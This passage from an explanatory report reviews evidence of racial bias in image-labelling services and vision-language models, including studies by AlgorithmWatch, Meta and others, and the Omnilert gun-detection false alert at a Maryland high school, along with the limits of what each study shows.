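Google's service had this slope for "Beauty", its only entry in the published list of race-sensitive labels. IBM's had 17 labels on the list, Clarifai's had 18 and Amazon's had none. The list omits slopes flatter than 0.03, results with a p-value of 0.001 or more, and plain labels such as "Face". Clarifai's service returned "singer" more often for Black faces and "skillful" more often for white ones. IBM's returned "President of the U.S." and "first lady" much more often as faces became Blacker, presumably because its training pictures included many of Barack and Michelle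 Obama. If so, it had learned a spurious correlation like the one AlgorithmWatch suspected, though the resulting labels were more flattering.

This is probably the best outside evidence in Google's favor. Google didn't announce a new label model until October 2020, so Joo and Kärkkäinen probably tested much the same model as AlgorithmWatch. Their method could also detect effects in Google's service. When they made faces more feminine, the labels "Fashion model" and "Secretary" became more common, with slopes more than twice as steep as the one for "Beauty".

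But the edits changed only the face and left the hands their original colour. If Google's service associated "gun" with dark skin next to the object, this test would have missed it. Photographs of people at work also seldom contain gun-shaped objects, so the label "gun" could depend strongly on race and still appear too rarely to reach the list.

Google's labels for faces later changed in ways that the company had not announced. Barlas, Krahn and colleagues (2022), in *Shifting Our Awareness, Taking Back Tags*, sent the same 597 portraits to five services in October 2018 and August 2021. The people in the portraits, 197 of them Black, all wear grey T-shirts and have neutral expressions. In 2021, Google's service no longer returned 17 of its 2018 labels, and it returned 35 new ones. Google had announced that it would remove "man" and "woman", but "beauty" and the labels for age had also disappeared.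 "Person", which Google had promised as the replacement for "man" and "woman", didn't appear on any of the portraits. Barlas and colleagues caution that a missing label may still be in the vocabulary but score too low to appear.

One of the new labels was "mammal", which Google's service had given only to the darker-skinned characters in AlgorithmWatch's cartoon test. The service also gave it to portrait photographs of people, which makes the cartoon result look a little less like a comparison with animals. Barlas and colleagues don't report who received the label, so darker skin may still have made "mammal" more likely.

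Their comparison of error rates by race leaves out Google because it measured how often each service used the right gender labels, and Google's no longer had any. With Amazon's service, the odds of a correct gender label were about 19% lower for Black people than for Asian people, the reference group. With Clarifai's, they were about 12% lower. The services from Microsoft and Imagga, a smaller company, showed no significant difference by race, but they recognised only 6% and 3% of the women as women, which left little room for accuracy to differ.

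### Models that answer questions about pictures

Vision-language models learn from pictures and text together. Users can ask them about a picture in ordinary words or have them choose the best description from any list, so the models don't depend on a fixed vocabulary.

Researchers at Meta gave an early warning about these models in *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models* (Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues, 2024). They cropped faces from 26,358 videos of people in seven countries and had several models rank about a thousand everyday categories for each face. They counted a result as harmful if most of the top five categories came from a list of 18 primates, the pig and the cockroach. In their summary, they report that harmful results were four to seven times as common for darker skin. The average rates were 72.9% for the darkest skin type and 21.6% for lighter skin,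 a ratio of just over three. For BLIP-2, a model from 2023, the rates were 44.5% and 6.7%, a ratio of nearly seven.

The design probably inflates the rates. Most of the categories are animals and objects, and the researchers added only two general labels for humans, "people" and "face". A model that ranks both first still has three places to fill, and for a close-up of a face, an ape may be a more obvious next guess than most objects. This is true for every skin tone, so it doesn't explain the gap. Harmful labels also became much rarer when people wore face masks, which suggests that the models relied partly on the nose and mouth and not on colour alone. The list of harmful labels contained no weapons.

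In *Ask Me Again Differently*, Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025) asked models about character instead, using a benchmark called GRAS (for gender, race, age and skin tone). They showed 5,010 pictures of faces to five small models that anyone can download, and asked whether the person had each of 100 traits, half good and half bad. They asked each question in five wordings, for about 2.5 million questions per model. To compare skin tones, they used 1,440 of the pictures, spread evenly over the ten tones of the Monk scale, and recorded the probability that each model assigned to "Yes".

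A trait counts against a model if this probability differs between groups at the 5% significance level in at least one of the five wordings. The GRAS score is the number of such traits out of 100, averaged over the four characteristics. Malik and colleagues treat 0 as the ideal, and all five models scored between 98 and 100.

These scores are less alarming than they sound. Even a perfectly fair model would probably score above 0, because every trait gets five comparisons and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the five were independent, each trait would have a 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, chance of at least one false alarm, so a fair model would score about 23. Scores near 100 are far above that and almost certainly reflect real differences between the groups of pictures, but they don't measure how large those differences are. With this many pictures, a difference too small to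 change any answer can still be statistically significant.

The direction of the differences is more informative. At each of the three darkest tones, the models gave "Yes" a higher probability than average, in at least one wording, for 80% or more of the bad traits, except for BLIP-2 at the darkest tone, with 10%. Three of the models did so for every bad trait at the second-darkest tone. The bad traits include "violent", and this is the closest result in GRAS to the association that AlgorithmWatch suspected. However, the results don't form a smooth scale from dark to light, because the lightest tone also scored above average on few of the good traits. The pictures also show different people, and Malik and colleagues didn't control for their expressions, so something other than skin tone may account for part of the pattern.

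Editing the same photograph avoids much of that problem. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with 48 photographs of people in six occupations. They used an image editor to make ten versions of each, one for every combination of five races and two genders, making 480 pictures in all. The edits changed the face and left the clothes, pose and background almost untouched. The researchers then tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in three ways.

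First, the researchers showed the models two versions of the same photograph and asked which person seemed to earn more, which seemed better educated, or which a user would feel more comfortable approaching. They used 2,160 pairs for each question, asked about each pair in both orders, and discarded answers that changed with the order. On income, the models often chose white men and seldom chose Black women. Gemini's win rates in match-ups between two groups were on average 43 percentage points away from an even split, or about 93 to 7. A forced choice can exaggerate a weak preference, though, because a model that leans only slightly towards one face may still pick it every time.

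The question about approaching someone comes closest to a judgment of danger. On that question, the models preferred women, the splits were mostly much smaller, and the ranking of the races varied from model to model. These results give little support to the idea that current models uniformly treat Black people as threatening, although the question asked about comfort rather than guns.

The other two tasks were to choose a salary or education bracket for one person, and to recommend a salary from a portrait and a short biography. The models placed most non-white groups in lower salary brackets than white people. The recommended salaries also shifted when only the face changed, but the size and direction of the shift depended on the model and the occupation. The gaps were largest for chief executives.

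Chen and colleagues also compared Gemini's answers about the edited photographs with its answers about ordinary photographs from an earlier benchmark. The salary brackets it chose for Black people differed from its overall pattern about five times as much with the ordinary photographs as with the edited ones. This suggests that clothing and setting contributed a good deal to the difference, as they may in photographs of people holding things. The comparison is rough, because the result for education was the opposite and the two collections also differ in other ways.

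None of these five studies tested whether skin tone affects how a program labels a held object. The closest was the baseball-bat scene in Fraser and Kiritchenko's experiment, where one chatbot mentioned a nonexistent gun. The face studies make it more believable that a program could associate dark skin with guns, but they don't measure how often Google's service, or any other, mistakes a thermometer or a phone for a gun.

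### Police cameras and a school in Maryland

Kayser-Bril's survey found that at least 11 local police forces in Europe were using software to analyse surveillance video when the thermometer story appeared. BriefCam argued that software without a skin-tone variable can't discriminate. It also said that its training pictures were free of "minority bias" but declined to provide evidence. The German research institute behind Mannheim's system made the better argument that its software analyses the movements of a three-dimensional body model, not the image itself. But none of the vendors or cities that Kayser-Bril contacted had audited whether their systems gave the same results for everyone.

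On 20 October 2025, Omnilert's gun-detection system at Kenwood High School in Maryland raised an alert about Taki Allen, a Black student who was eating Doritos outside after football practice. The company's staff review possible guns before alerting a school. According to Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m. and safety officials had cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to a school police officer, and police arrived at 7:23. Allen and three other Black teenagers allege that officers with guns drawn ordered them to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. They sued Omnilert, the county, and school and police officials on 17 November 2026.

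The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, alleges in *Lawyers’ Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026) that the system reported a 90% probability of a gun. That number is a confidence score, and the system's record suggests that it is not the chance of a real threat. According to Matthews's *What is Omnilalert?* (2026), Maryland's education inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects its software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts it then forwarded required a call to the police. The lawsuit alleges that more than 99% of alerts were false, which goes further than the inspector general did, because some alerts involved replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look. Omnilert could require a higher score before flagging an object, but it would then miss more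 real guns. A student injured in a 2025 school shooting in Nashville is already suing the company for allegedly missing one.

The Baltimore Banner reported that the inspector general concluded Omnilert's system "did not show any bias" because it considers only moving objects and not a person's race or gender. BriefCam made the same argument, which has the same weakness here if the software works from colour video. The inspector general attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand, while Omnilert cited factors including the lighting on the bag. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that racial bias played a part. He also doubts that the principal would have reported white students.

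These accounts contain no evidence linking the false alert to skin colour. The claims the students' lawyers list in *Omnilert Litigation* concern unlawful searches, inadequate procedures and negligence. Omnilert's system is also a different product from Google's, so proof of bias in one would not prove bias in the other. But Baltimore County has a record of thousands of alerts since 2023, nearly all of which needed no police response. AlgorithmWatch had no such record. An auditor could sort these alerts by the skin tone of the person in the picture and compare the totals with how often students of each skin tone pass the cameras.
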